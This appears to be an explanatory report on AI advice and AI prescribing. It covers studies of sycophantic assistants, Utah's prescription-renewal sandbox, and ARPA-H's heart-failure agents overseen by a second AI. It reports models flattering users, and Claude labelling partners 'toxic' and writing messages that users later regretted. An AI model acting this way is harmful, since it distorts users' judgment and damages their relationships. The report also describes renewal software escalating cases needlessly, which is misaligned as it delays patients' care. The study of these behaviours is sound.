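A dilemma about a relative often involves a quarrel. Suppose a woman's brother wants their mother to stay at home, and she asks the assistant whether he is being selfish. A *sycophantic* assistant, one that tells users what they want to hear, would probably agree with her.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models for sycophancy and found that, on average, the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, are now several generations old,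 so today's rates may differ.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to see what such approval does. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a model over eight rounds of messages. The team randomly assigned them a model that approved of their actions or one that disapproved. Compared with participants who had the disapproving model, those with the approving model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

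Participants still rated the approving replies as better and were more likely to want to use the model again. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not weaken its effect on their judgment.

These experiments compare an approving model with a disapproving one, and neither gives balanced advice. According to the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the disapproving model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Without a neutral group, the experiments can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Some participants in the real conflicts may also have been in the right, and a model that led them to apologize anyway would not have helped them. The experiments do show that a model's stance can change how people see their own quarrels after a single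 conversation.

### When the user only carries out the answer

An assistant that recommends a care home only gives advice (A1 on the autonomy scale), but in practice the user can hand over the decision one step at a time. The daughter asks what she should do, and the assistant recommends the care home. She asks how to tell her brother, and it writes a message, which she copies and sends. She pastes in his angry reply and asks what to say next. By the end of the week the family has fallen out and her mother's name is on a contract. The daughter approved every step but never compared the options herself, which Chang would call drifting.

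Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this pattern in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the team had language models rate each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace her value judgments or lead her to act against her own values. The models also summarized groups of similar conversations.

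Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. When the team included moderate cases, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% for software development. These figures measure the potential for harm, since a user who asks the assistant to judge her marriage may ignore the answer. The researchers also accept that deferring to someone else's judgment is often harmless.

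In some conversations about relationships, Claude called the user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to break up, without helping her work out what she wanted. Other users repeatedly asked what to say to someone they were dating, and Claude gave them messages ready to send and told them how many hours to wait. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote or helped them write, and many regretted it. Some wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition.

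The team found signs in 0.018% of all conversations that the user had acted against her own values. The true rate is probably higher, because the method detects regret only if the user expresses it in the same conversation. The team found no confirmed case of a user adopting a value judgment that wasn't her own, but a user who did so might never notice.

A user can rely heavily on an assistant and still make her own decision. For example, a woman writing to her brother about a family matter could ask the assistant to draft the message, delete the sentence that doesn't sound like her and send the rest. One sign that she has decided for herself is that she can give her own reasons for the decision and name something that would change her mind. If her only reason is that the assistant recommended it, nobody has reviewed the decision, yet her family will hold her responsible for what she sends.

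People examine some of the advice they get. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less likely to adopt an AI system's moral advice when the system justified it badly. This scrutiny protects them from weak arguments but not from persuasive ones based on incomplete facts.

### Hearing one side

In a family conflict, the assistant usually hears from only one person. For example, a daughter might write that her brother never helps with their mother. He might say that he pays for their mother's heating and calls her every night, and that she has begged him not to let anyone move her. The daughter may be honest and still leave this out, because she doesn't know it or doesn't think it's important.

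Her complaint is weaker evidence about her brother than it appears. Suppose the assistant initially puts the chance that he really does too little at 50%. If exhausted carers complain about a sibling in 90% of cases where the complaint would be fair and 60% of cases where it wouldn't, her message raises that chance only to 60%. An assistant that replies "your brother is clearly avoiding his responsibilities" claims far more than it can know. Sharma's team often found this kind of error. Among the conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, the most common subject was what someone else thought or felt.

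More data about the user doesn't solve this problem. With a year of the daughter's messages, an assistant would have much more information about her worries and how she argues, but still only her account of her brother. It could then make its advice more convincing to her without making it fairer to him. Neither her brother nor their mother, whose life is most affected, can correct an account they don't know she gave.

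### Three proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is for the assistant to ask questions before it gives advice. For the daughter, the most useful question is probably "What does your mother want?", followed by whether anyone has assessed what help would make her mother's home safe. Such questions can reveal a missing fact or a value she hasn't mentioned, but they can't supply her brother's side if she doesn't know it. For users, Malwarebytes' *Asking AI for personal advice is a bad idea, Stanford study shows* (2026) reports a suggestion from the UK AI Security Institute to turn statements into questions, because emphatic statements encourage flattery. The daughter would write "Is my brother being selfish?" instead of "My brother is being selfish."

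An assistant can also present the other person's side. Cheng's team found that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their perspective less often, which may be one reason those replies made people less willing to apologize. That analysis was exploratory, and the team didn't test whether adding the other perspective to an otherwise approving reply would help. The assistant would also have to guess what the brother thinks, so it should offer possibilities and suggest that she ask him. Presenting the other side can do harm when one person is in danger. A woman who describes being beaten needs help getting to safety, and an assistant that speculates about her partner's reasons could persuade her to stay.

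A third option is to decline to choose. This fits Chang's argument when the options are on a par, but it is a poor answer to a question that facts can settle. If the mother can't get out of bed without help and nobody is there at night, the assistant should say that the current arrangement is unsafe. Declining may also come across as approval, as neutral replies often did when Cheng's team tried them. A daughter who has already made up her mind could take "only you can decide this" as permission.

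The remedies work better together. The assistant could work out the costs, state which arrangements are unsafe and ask what the mother wants. If two workable options remain, it could explain that the choice depends on how much independence matters compared with safety, and leave that to the mother. This takes longer than giving a verdict, and users may like it less. Sharma's team found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their judgment. Developers who train models on such ratings risk rewarding the behavior these remedies are meant to prevent.

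For that reason, Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will correct flattery, and suggest that regulators could require tests for it before a model's release. One test could present the same family quarrel twice, first as told by the daughter and then as told by her brother. The model would fail if its reply to each sibling called the other selfish.

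## Prescriptions renewed and written by software in Utah

Unlike an assistant's advice, a prescription has legal force because it allows a pharmacist to dispense a medicine. Normally only a licensed clinician can issue one, but Utah has waived that rule for a few companies to test whether software can do part of the work. Doctronic, a New York company that offers free AI health chats and paid video visits with doctors, uses software to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Nolla Health's software has issued initial prescriptions for acne since October 2026.

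### One renewal

Suppose a 61-year-old man in rural Utah takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. He has no refills left, and his clinic can't see him for six weeks. If he asks Doctronic to renew his prescription, his request follows the steps in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the title calls it a draft, the state and the company signed the agreement in October 2025.

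Doctronic first has to tell him that he is dealing with an AI system, how it will use his data and how he can complain to the state. He creates a free account, and an outside company checks his identity. He then photographs his pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the photo and checks that the name matches his. It looks him up in Surescripts, a network with records of the medicines pharmacies have dispensed. If Surescripts lists a more recent prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician.

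If the records match, the software asks why he takes lisinopril, whether it is working, and whether he has noticed side effects or new symptoms. It asks about allergies, recent illnesses and any lab tests he was due, and checks his other medicines and supplements for interactions. It then compares all this with clinical guidelines. If it finds no problem, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to change the dose or start a new drug. Each renewal costs $4, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

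The software sends the case to a physician if the patient's answers conflict, if the condition is too complex for the guidelines, or if the drug may be harming the patient. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer the renewal to one of Doctronic's physicians.

The man asks for each renewal himself, whereas someone with an insulin pump agrees once to thousands of doses, so his own agreement is less of a problem here. But the program could remove the physician's approval of each case, which protects him from risks he may not know about.

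### Three phases of review

Under the agreement, physicians review less as the program goes on. In phase one, a physician licensed in Utah reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. This is A2 on the five-level autonomy scale, since a human confirms each action. In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and physicians review all of them afterward. In phase three, physicians review only 5–10% of renewals each month. Both later phases are A3, because the renewals are delegated actions.

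The agreement originally ended phase one after 250 patients. The state has since tightened that rule, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of medicines now advances separately, which requires 250 prescriptions within that group and the office's approval.

The program is still in phase one. In January, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described it as the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills, and some news reports described renewals without physician involvement. But in October, a Hungarian news report, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), still described a doctor approving every recommendation. The agreement's initial 12 months ended that month, and the office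 has to decide on any extension.

### The rules Utah set aside

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can sign a *regulatory mitigation agreement*, in which the state promises not to enforce particular rules against one company for a limited time. The agency that regulates the profession, here the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign. Such programs are often called regulatory sandboxes.

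The division agreed to relax several telehealth rules for Doctronic and not to treat its software's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also agreed not to discipline a clinician for being the named prescriber on a renewal, as long as the clinician does nothing else in the case. In return, Doctronic must report to the office every month and may not sell patients' data or use it for advertising. Privacy law still applies, and patients can still sue. Either the office or the company can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

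A state cannot waive federal law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law, like Utah's, technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene. Becker's Hospital Review reports that in January the agency declined to comment and said the matter was outside its purview. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, said the agency might leave such programs to the states or might later require authorization. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, said the state had dealt with what fell under its own authority and would leave the rest to the FDA. Doctronic therefore depends on federal regulators not intervening, and their policy could change.

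The permitted list has about 190 drugs, most of them for common long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, high cholesterol, diabetes, asthma and depression. It also includes birth control. The company left out controlled substances, such as opioids and stimulants, and all injectable drugs. But the list includes blood thinners and steroids, which can do serious harm if a patient's condition has changed.

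### The five-month results

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed in 91% of cases. A second physician reviewed the case when the first wanted more information, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

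Of 100 requests, the software recommended renewing 72. The first physician accepted about 66 of them and questioned six or seven. The second physician would have renewed about four of those, leaving two that both physicians questioned. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* explains that the physicians who disagreed wanted more information, such as a lab result to confirm that the drug was still suitable.

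Doctronic arranged a telehealth appointment with a physician for each of the 28 requests that the software escalated. Physicians found about 19 of these escalations appropriate and nine overly cautious. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) quotes the state as saying that overcaution is welcome in a new system and that the state is in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, a physician and co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of these cases. This would lower the threshold for renewal, so the agreement rates measured at the old threshold might no longer hold.

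The 97% figure favors the software because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. The second review could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the accepted renewals and questioned 5% of them, both physicians would have agreed with about 86% of the software's recommendations. The 91% figure better measures how often one physician would have done the same as the software.

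The physicians who reviewed the software's decisions work for Doctronic, which wants the program to advance. They also judged each case using the information the software had gathered. If the man on lisinopril has been fainting and it doesn't come up in his exchange with the software, the physician will probably approve the renewal too, and the case will count as agreement. A better test would have an independent clinician question some of the patients again and read their medical records.

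The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the state's Medical Licensing Board, lists an independent evaluation as started and says a third party will check the company's data. The state does not appear to have published the results of either yet. According to the slides, the reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests some of the 9% reflects ordinary differences between doctors, but it doesn't rule out mistakes that the software and the reviewers share.

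Doctronic cites its own study as further evidence. In 500 online urgent-care visits, its AI matched the clinician's treatment plan in 99.2% of cases, but matched the main diagnosis in only 81%. The company's founders co-wrote the study, and urgent care is a different task from renewing a drug someone has taken for years.

### What 250 cases can show

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give the number of cases, so we can't tell how precise the percentages are. If there were 250 requests, the software recommended about 180 renewals, and an agreement rate of 91% would be compatible with a true rate between 86% and 94%. If there were only 50 requests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%.

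Small samples are even less informative about rare harms. If nobody suffers serious harm in the first 250 cases, the true rate of serious harm could still plausibly be as high as about 1.2%. This estimate comes from the *rule of three*. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no serious harm in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat a rate as compatible with the data unless this chance is below 5%, which happens when *n* × *p* is more than about 3. The highest plausible rate is therefore about 3/*n*, or 3/250 in this case.

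If the true rate were that high, 100,000 renewals would seriously harm 1,200 people. The real rate is probably far lower, since doctors renew these drugs every day and most patients take them without trouble, but 250 cases are too few to show that. The 1,250 cases in phases one and two would lower the limit to 0.24%. To show that serious harm occurs less than once in 10,000 renewals, the company would need about 30,000 cases without any.

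The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and that someone would notice every harm. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, says that many patients come back immediately for a second or third prescription. A patient with three prescriptions counts as three cases but has only one medical history, so 250 prescriptions are weaker evidence than 250 patients would be.

In phase one, a physician can stop a bad renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, so the absence of harm is also weak evidence about the software alone. The number of recommended renewals that would have been dangerous would be more useful. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the program, says that Doctronic rated the cases in which its software and physicians disagreed as ranging from no risk to minor-to-moderate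 risk. Neither the company nor the public had reported any serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to trick the software found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

An overall count can also hide a dangerous group of drugs. If only 10 of the first 250 prescriptions were for blood thinners and none did harm, the rate of harm for blood thinners could still be as high as 26%, using the exact formula, which is better than the shortcut for so few cases. Under the original rule, blood thinners could have moved to phase two because of hundreds of safe renewals of cholesterol and allergy drugs. The new rule requires 250 prescriptions for each group, which makes that much less likely, provided that the drugs in each group have similar risks.

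### The licensing board calls for suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, sent a letter asking the state to suspend the program immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it. They wrote that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, although the agreement provides for sharing performance results with the state medical board.

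The board mainly argues that each prescription renewal is a medical decision. The physician has to check whether the dose is still right, whether the drug still works and whether new side effects or interactions have appeared. Without that check, patients may spend months or years on a treatment that no longer suits them. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, says that when a patient mentions a headache or a rash at a renewal visit, the clinician has to judge whether the drug is causing it.

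The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), the two offices replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the program already met the usual standard of care. They said several medical professionals had examined the proposal before launch, and the state could change or cancel the program if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also criticized the board for sending the letter without deciding on it in a public meeting, and invited its members to review the data.

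This reply answers the concern about present safety better than the one about later phases. The board objected to renewals without a physician's assessment, which would begin in phase two. The state can fairly say that it has not authorized that step yet. But its agreement describes the step, and the reply doesn't specify what level of agreement or how low a rate of harm would justify it.

Doctronic said it was following the process as designed, with a physician overseeing every prescription in the first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and medical students, wrote to the board urging it to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

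### The harm of missed medicine

The best argument for the program is that some people don't get their medicine at all. Twenty-four of Utah's 29 counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county, according to Doctronic's proposal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written two weeks after the board's letter, cites an estimate that 22% of the state's adults have no primary care provider. It also cites research that links missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

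Easier renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. People also stop taking medicine because they have side effects, forget or feel well. Pavelle puts the share due to "friction" in getting a prescription at about 30%, but he includes people who can't afford their drugs, and a quicker renewal doesn't help them much. According to the status report, the office has no robust evidence of benefits so far, only anecdotes about things like service at night and in several languages.

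Whether the program does more good than harm depends on rates that nobody has measured. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 people use it, 500 of them would otherwise have gone a month without medicine, and one in 100 of those 500 would have ended up in hospital. The program then prevents five hospital stays. If it wrongly renews one prescription in 1,000 and a fifth of those errors put someone in hospital, it causes two stays. If it wrongly renews four in 1,000, it causes eight and does more harm than good. A sample of 250 cases is too small to distinguish between those two error rates.

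Patients may get most of the benefit even if physicians keep reviewing renewals. In phase one, a patient can already request a renewal from home at any hour and have a physician check it. The deaths from missed medicine are therefore a reason to make renewals easier, but they justify dropping the review only if physicians are too few, too slow or too expensive to keep up. Doctronic's founders argue that they will be. In an essay that Marginal Revolution quotes, they write that computing costs fall about tenfold every five years while demand for care keeps rising, so an AI consultation that costs a few dollars today will soon cost pennies.

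Doctors' reviews also vary in quality. The memorandum describes clinics where a covering clinician works through a queue of renewal requests without looking closely at each patient's recent tests. Utah lets pharmacists give an emergency refill, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, based on the pharmacy's own records. Software that asks every patient every question may well be more thorough than a hurried doctor. But Oskowitz's claim, reported by Becker's Hospital Review, that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor" goes far beyond any evidence the program has produced.

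### A dispensing record is not a medical record

The memorandum is mainly about whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's medical records. Surescripts shows which drugs the patient has collected, but it does not reliably show lab results, blood pressure, new diagnoses or the notes from the last appointment.

Suppose a blood test shows that a woman's kidneys are failing, and her doctor tells her to stop taking metformin, a diabetes drug. If nobody cancels the old prescription, Surescripts may still list it as active. If she misunderstood the doctor, she may ask Doctronic to renew it. The assistant in the earlier ibuprofen example could fill the gap in the records by asking the patient, but this woman may not know her test result.

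The office considered three options. Option A would allow a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's records or the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment. Option B would require Doctronic to recommend one of these but let the patient decline and record the reason. Option C would leave the program as it was.

The office recommended B. It argued that A would shut out people without a regular doctor, who may gain most from the program, and would hold Doctronic to a higher standard than many clinics and pharmacies meet. But it conceded that past records matter most for long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats. An emergency doctor without the records can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her, but a chat program can do neither.

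The office also reasoned that records matter less because the drug list leaves out medicines that require routine lab monitoring. That claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of its memorandum. The office gives kidney tests for people on metformin, a listed drug, as an example of useful lab results, and it proposes requiring recent results for several other listed drugs.

Those proposals respond to concerns that members of the medicine and pharmacy boards had raised about particular drugs. The office wanted to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding, painkillers and planned operations before each refill, and any worrying answer would send the case to a physician. These patients would start with a 30-day supply, see a physician after about 90 days and then twice a year, and need current lab results on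 file. The software would no longer renew short courses of steroids. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, it would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache medicines. Its slides for the board also list better access to medical records as a change to the program, but don't specify which option the state adopted. The proposals for blood thinners are close to what a careful doctor would do, but they reduce the advantage of automation because patients would still have to see a physician twice a year.

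### Who answers for a bad renewal

The memorandum also found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice." The terms denied that the service created a doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient paying $4 a month for renewals would have spent $24 in six months, so one who had a stroke after a wrong renewal could have claimed at most $200 under these terms.

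The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. It reasoned that Doctronic was exercising the kind of judgment for which doctors face malpractice claims. The office now says that companies in its programs may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and that they must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or self-insure. Doctronic says it has such a policy.

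Insurance helps a patient only if someone is liable. Normally, the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for problems it causes. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it's unclear whether the company behind an AI system has the same responsibility. Courts have not settled the question, mainly because few patients have brought such claims.

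The state answers that every prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, who is accountable for it. In phase three, though, that physician would not have seen most of the renewals issued in her name. The office also says that licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched," but the agreement protects a clinician from discipline when her only part in a renewal was to let it be issued in her name. An injured patient could still sue, but the state would have given up one of its usual ways to make the named prescriber careful and would have to rely more on its power over the company.

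### First prescriptions for acne

Nolla's program began on 5 October 2026. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a patient scans her face with the app and enters her medical history. The software scores the acne from clear to severe, chooses one of eight creams, gels or other topical medicines, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. The app costs about $5 a month and custom-mixed medicines about $50 a month, while a typical dermatologist visit costs $150–300.

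Doctronic's software starts from a diagnosis that a clinician has already made, while Nolla's has to make the diagnosis. If it mistakes another skin disease for acne, there is no earlier prescription to check the diagnosis against. But the likely harm is much smaller. Luis Wenus, Nolla's founder, points out that the usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and that some of the drugs are sold without a prescription. A patient can also easily stop using the wrong cream. The office's own rule is to require more evidence when harm is greater and harder to undo, so first prescriptions for acne can reasonably come before unreviewed renewals of blood thinners.

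The review stages resemble Doctronic's but are stricter at the start. Two physicians must independently approve every prescription in the first stage, which lasts four weeks and covers at least 100 patients, according to The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already*. For the next 400 patients, the software sends prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, physicians check at least 10% each month.

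To leave the first stage, Nolla needs an agreement rate of at least 95% and no missed *hard stops*. A hard stop is a condition that must block the prescription or send the case to a human, such as pregnancy, severe acne or an age under 18. A clean record is weaker evidence when fewer patients had such a condition. If five of the first 100 patients had one and the software caught all five, it could still miss up to 45% of such cases in the long run. A face scan can't reveal an early pregnancy, so the software relies on the patient to report one, as an online doctor usually would.

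Legion Health, which refills psychiatric medicines in another Utah program, faces higher thresholds, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The table compares the three.

| Program | Review before release | Review of every case afterward | Later checks | Agreement needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | 250 prescriptions per group of medicines | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No figure in the signed agreement |
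| Legion Health, psychiatric refills | 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random monthly sample | Above 98%, then above 99% |
| Nolla, first acne prescriptions | At least 100 patients, two physicians each | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

Doctronic's 91% would fail both of the other companies' thresholds. Its 97% would pass Nolla's but not Legion's. The companies may count agreement differently, so this doesn't show that Doctronic's software is worse. But whether software passes can depend on the definition, so the state should set both the definition and the threshold before it sees any results.

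### August AI and Expect Fitness

The state announced two more programs along with Nolla's. August AI, like Doctronic, will refill existing prescriptions for adults in stable health. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), August AI compares each request with Surescripts data and checks for drug interactions, gaps in treatment and signs that the patient is suicidal. Prescribers will at first review each refill before it is released, and in later phases only afterward.

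Expect Fitness offers exercise programs for women with urinary incontinence, pelvic pain or pelvic floor problems after childbirth. Its software assigns a diagnosis code based on a questionnaire and drafts a home exercise plan, which a licensed physical therapist reviews during the first phase. Gentle exercises rarely do lasting damage. The greater danger is that the questionnaire could miss another cause of pelvic pain that a physical examination might find. Neither company can reduce human oversight without written approval from regulators.

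### After the dispute

The licensing board did not get the suspension it asked for, but it gained a role in later decisions. It now has a working group on AI that meets regularly with the policy office and comments on new proposals. Nolla was the first company to meet the board before approval, HealthDay reports, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of its prescriptions. That oversight should make Nolla's agreement rate more credible than one produced entirely by its own doctors. The state has also asked the board to help assess about 40 more proposals.

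The office has also become more explicit about what happens after an accident. In the two programs that diagnose and treat, Nolla's and Expect Fitness's, the company must report a severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours. The software then stops acting alone, and humans go back to reviewing every case. That rule works only if the company hears about the event. A patient who has a bad reaction may go to a hospital that doesn't know about the app, and a monthly check of one prescription in ten would probably miss her case.

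## A heart-failure agent watched by a second AI system

Each of Utah's programs handles one prescription at a time. People with heart failure, whose hearts cannot pump enough blood for the body's needs, take several drugs, and someone has to adjust the doses repeatedly over months. Through a program called ADVOCATE, the US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is paying three companies to build AI agents that would make many of these adjustments. It is also paying Stanford University to build a second AI system to supervise the agents. The awards became public in September 2026, so the designs and trials described here are plans, with no results yet.

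### Why doses rise in steps

Doctors treat heart failure with four classes of drug. In a process called *dose titration*, they start each drug at a low dose and raise it gradually toward a target, checking after every step that the patient tolerates it. According to Atman Health (2026), one of the three companies, the checks cover kidney function, other lab values and blood pressure. A wrong step can raise the patient's potassium, injure her kidneys or disturb her heart rhythm badly enough to send her to an emergency department.

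Going slowly is dangerous too, because the patient misses the full benefit of drugs that reduce illness and deaths. Suppose a woman needs ten changes to reach her target doses. If her doctor makes one at each appointment, every three months, that takes two and a half years. With a change every two weeks, it takes 20 weeks. Tempus, another of the companies, reports that nearly half of people with heart failure die within five years of diagnosis, so a two-year delay uses up much of the time in which the drugs could help her.

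Atman cites patient registries in which only about 1% of eligible patients were on target doses of at least three of the four drug classes. Some of the others probably couldn't tolerate more medication, and Atman has a commercial interest because it is selling a remedy. But *Digital and algorithmic strategies for guideline-directed medical therapy initiation and up-titration* (Gautam, GC and colleagues, 2026) also describes underuse and incomplete titration as common. One cause is a shortage of specialists, since 1,454 of the 3,143 US counties have no practicing cardiologist. Another is that every titration step requires a new clinical decision, which *Telemonitored standardized titration for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction* identifies as a source of delay.

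### Titration by smart speaker and by phone

The trial closest to ADVOCATE's aims was a diabetes trial that ended in 2022. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) describes how 16 adults with type 2 diabetes used a smart speaker to help adjust their once-daily background insulin, while clinicians adjusted the doses of 16 others as usual. Each speaker user's clinician first set a starting dose, a target range for morning glucose and rules for changing the dose. The patients then reported their glucose and insulin use in a daily conversation of about two minutes, and the software applied the rules. The AI handled the conversation but could not choose doses itself.

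Half the patients with the speaker reached their best dose within 15 days, while fewer than half of the usual-care group reached it in eight weeks. At the end, 13 of the 16 patients with the speaker had their glucose under control, compared with 4 of the 16 in usual care. The speaker group had 11 mild episodes of low glucose, and the software reduced the dose after each one. The usual-care group had 10, and neither group had a severe one. Because only 16 patients used the speaker, the true risk of a severe episode over eight weeks could still have been as high as about 17%.

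The software changed doses an average of 7.3 times per patient, compared with 1.6 times for the clinicians. That difference probably explains much of the benefit. A nurse who phoned every morning and followed the same rules might have done as well, so the trial is better evidence for frequent adjustment than for the software's judgment.

Researchers have tested faster remote titration of heart-failure drugs, but with humans making the decisions. *Digital consults in heart failure care* reports a randomized trial with 150 patients. Half sent in measurements from home, and their clinicians received a digital summary and guideline recommendations before each remote consultation. Over 12 weeks, a score for how fully patients received the recommended drugs rose by a median of 1.19 points in this group and 0.08 in usual care. Unlike usual practice, the telemonitored titration study set an eight-week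 schedule in advance and allowed departures only for objective reasons such as vital signs, blood tests or side effects. It had no randomized comparison group.

*Nurse-Led, Remote Optimisation of Guideline-Directed Medical Therapy in Patients with Heart Failure* describes an Australian program in which AI supported nurses and more patients received each of the four drug classes. *Pharmacist-led rapid uptitration clinic in heart failure patients with reduced ejection fraction* reports that pharmacists in Britain could safely raise doses without seeing patients in person. For high blood pressure, *Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Digital Health for Hypertension* cites TASMIN-SR, a randomized trial in which patients who monitored themselves and adjusted their own drugs lowered their blood pressure more than patients receiving usual care.

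These studies make a good case for faster titration, but Gautam and colleagues are still uncertain about the comparative effectiveness of the digital methods. The heart-failure studies enrolled people with a *reduced ejection fraction*, meaning the heart's main chamber pumps out too small a share of its blood with each beat. According to ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the program also covers people whose ejection fraction is preserved.

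Heart-failure treatment is also harder to automate than insulin dosing. An insulin pump can measure the effect of a dose within hours and adjust the next one, while a heart-failure agent may not detect a rise in a patient's potassium until her next blood test.

### What the agent may do

ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (January 2026) sets out requirements for an agent that a clinician would prescribe to a patient, like a drug. The healthcare organization would control the agent and define its tasks. The agent would read the patient's medical records and wearable data, answer the patient's questions, manage prescription orders and change existing prescriptions. Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who runs the program, told Fierce Healthcare (*The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*) that it should be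 able to do what a cardiologist can do over the phone, such as increase the dose of a medicine.

Changing a dose without a clinician's approval is a delegated action, at level A3 on the autonomy scale. ARPA-H told applicants that "more automation is preferred". Apadula reports in *ARPA-H’s ADVOCATE Program* that a later amendment made a high degree of automation a main criterion for choosing teams. But in the January document, ARPA-H also asks health systems to require clinicians' approval in high-risk situations. A hospital could let the agent raise the dose of one drug on its own but require approval for another drug that often raises potassium.

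A patient who accepts the agent consents in advance to its later dose changes, but the target doses may not match what the patient wants. Suppose a man of 84 feels dizzy on a higher dose and would rather be steady on his feet than live some months longer. An agent that pursues the target would keep trying to raise his dose whenever his blood pressure allowed. ARPA-H wants the agents to adapt to patients' preferences in more than 95% of interactions by the end of the second year. For this man, adapting should mean accepting a lower dose as the goal, as well as speaking to him in the way he likes.

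### Three designs

Atman separates conversation from treatment decisions. A language model reads the records and talks to the patient by phone or chat. ARPA-H describes the system as voice-first and says it chooses questions by how useful the answers are likely to be. A separate *deterministic* engine, which always gives the same output for the same input, makes the clinical decisions. It contains more than 9,000 clinical criteria and 6,900 titration profiles. The engine checks for reasons not to give a drug before proposing it, and records the logic and evidence behind each recommendation.

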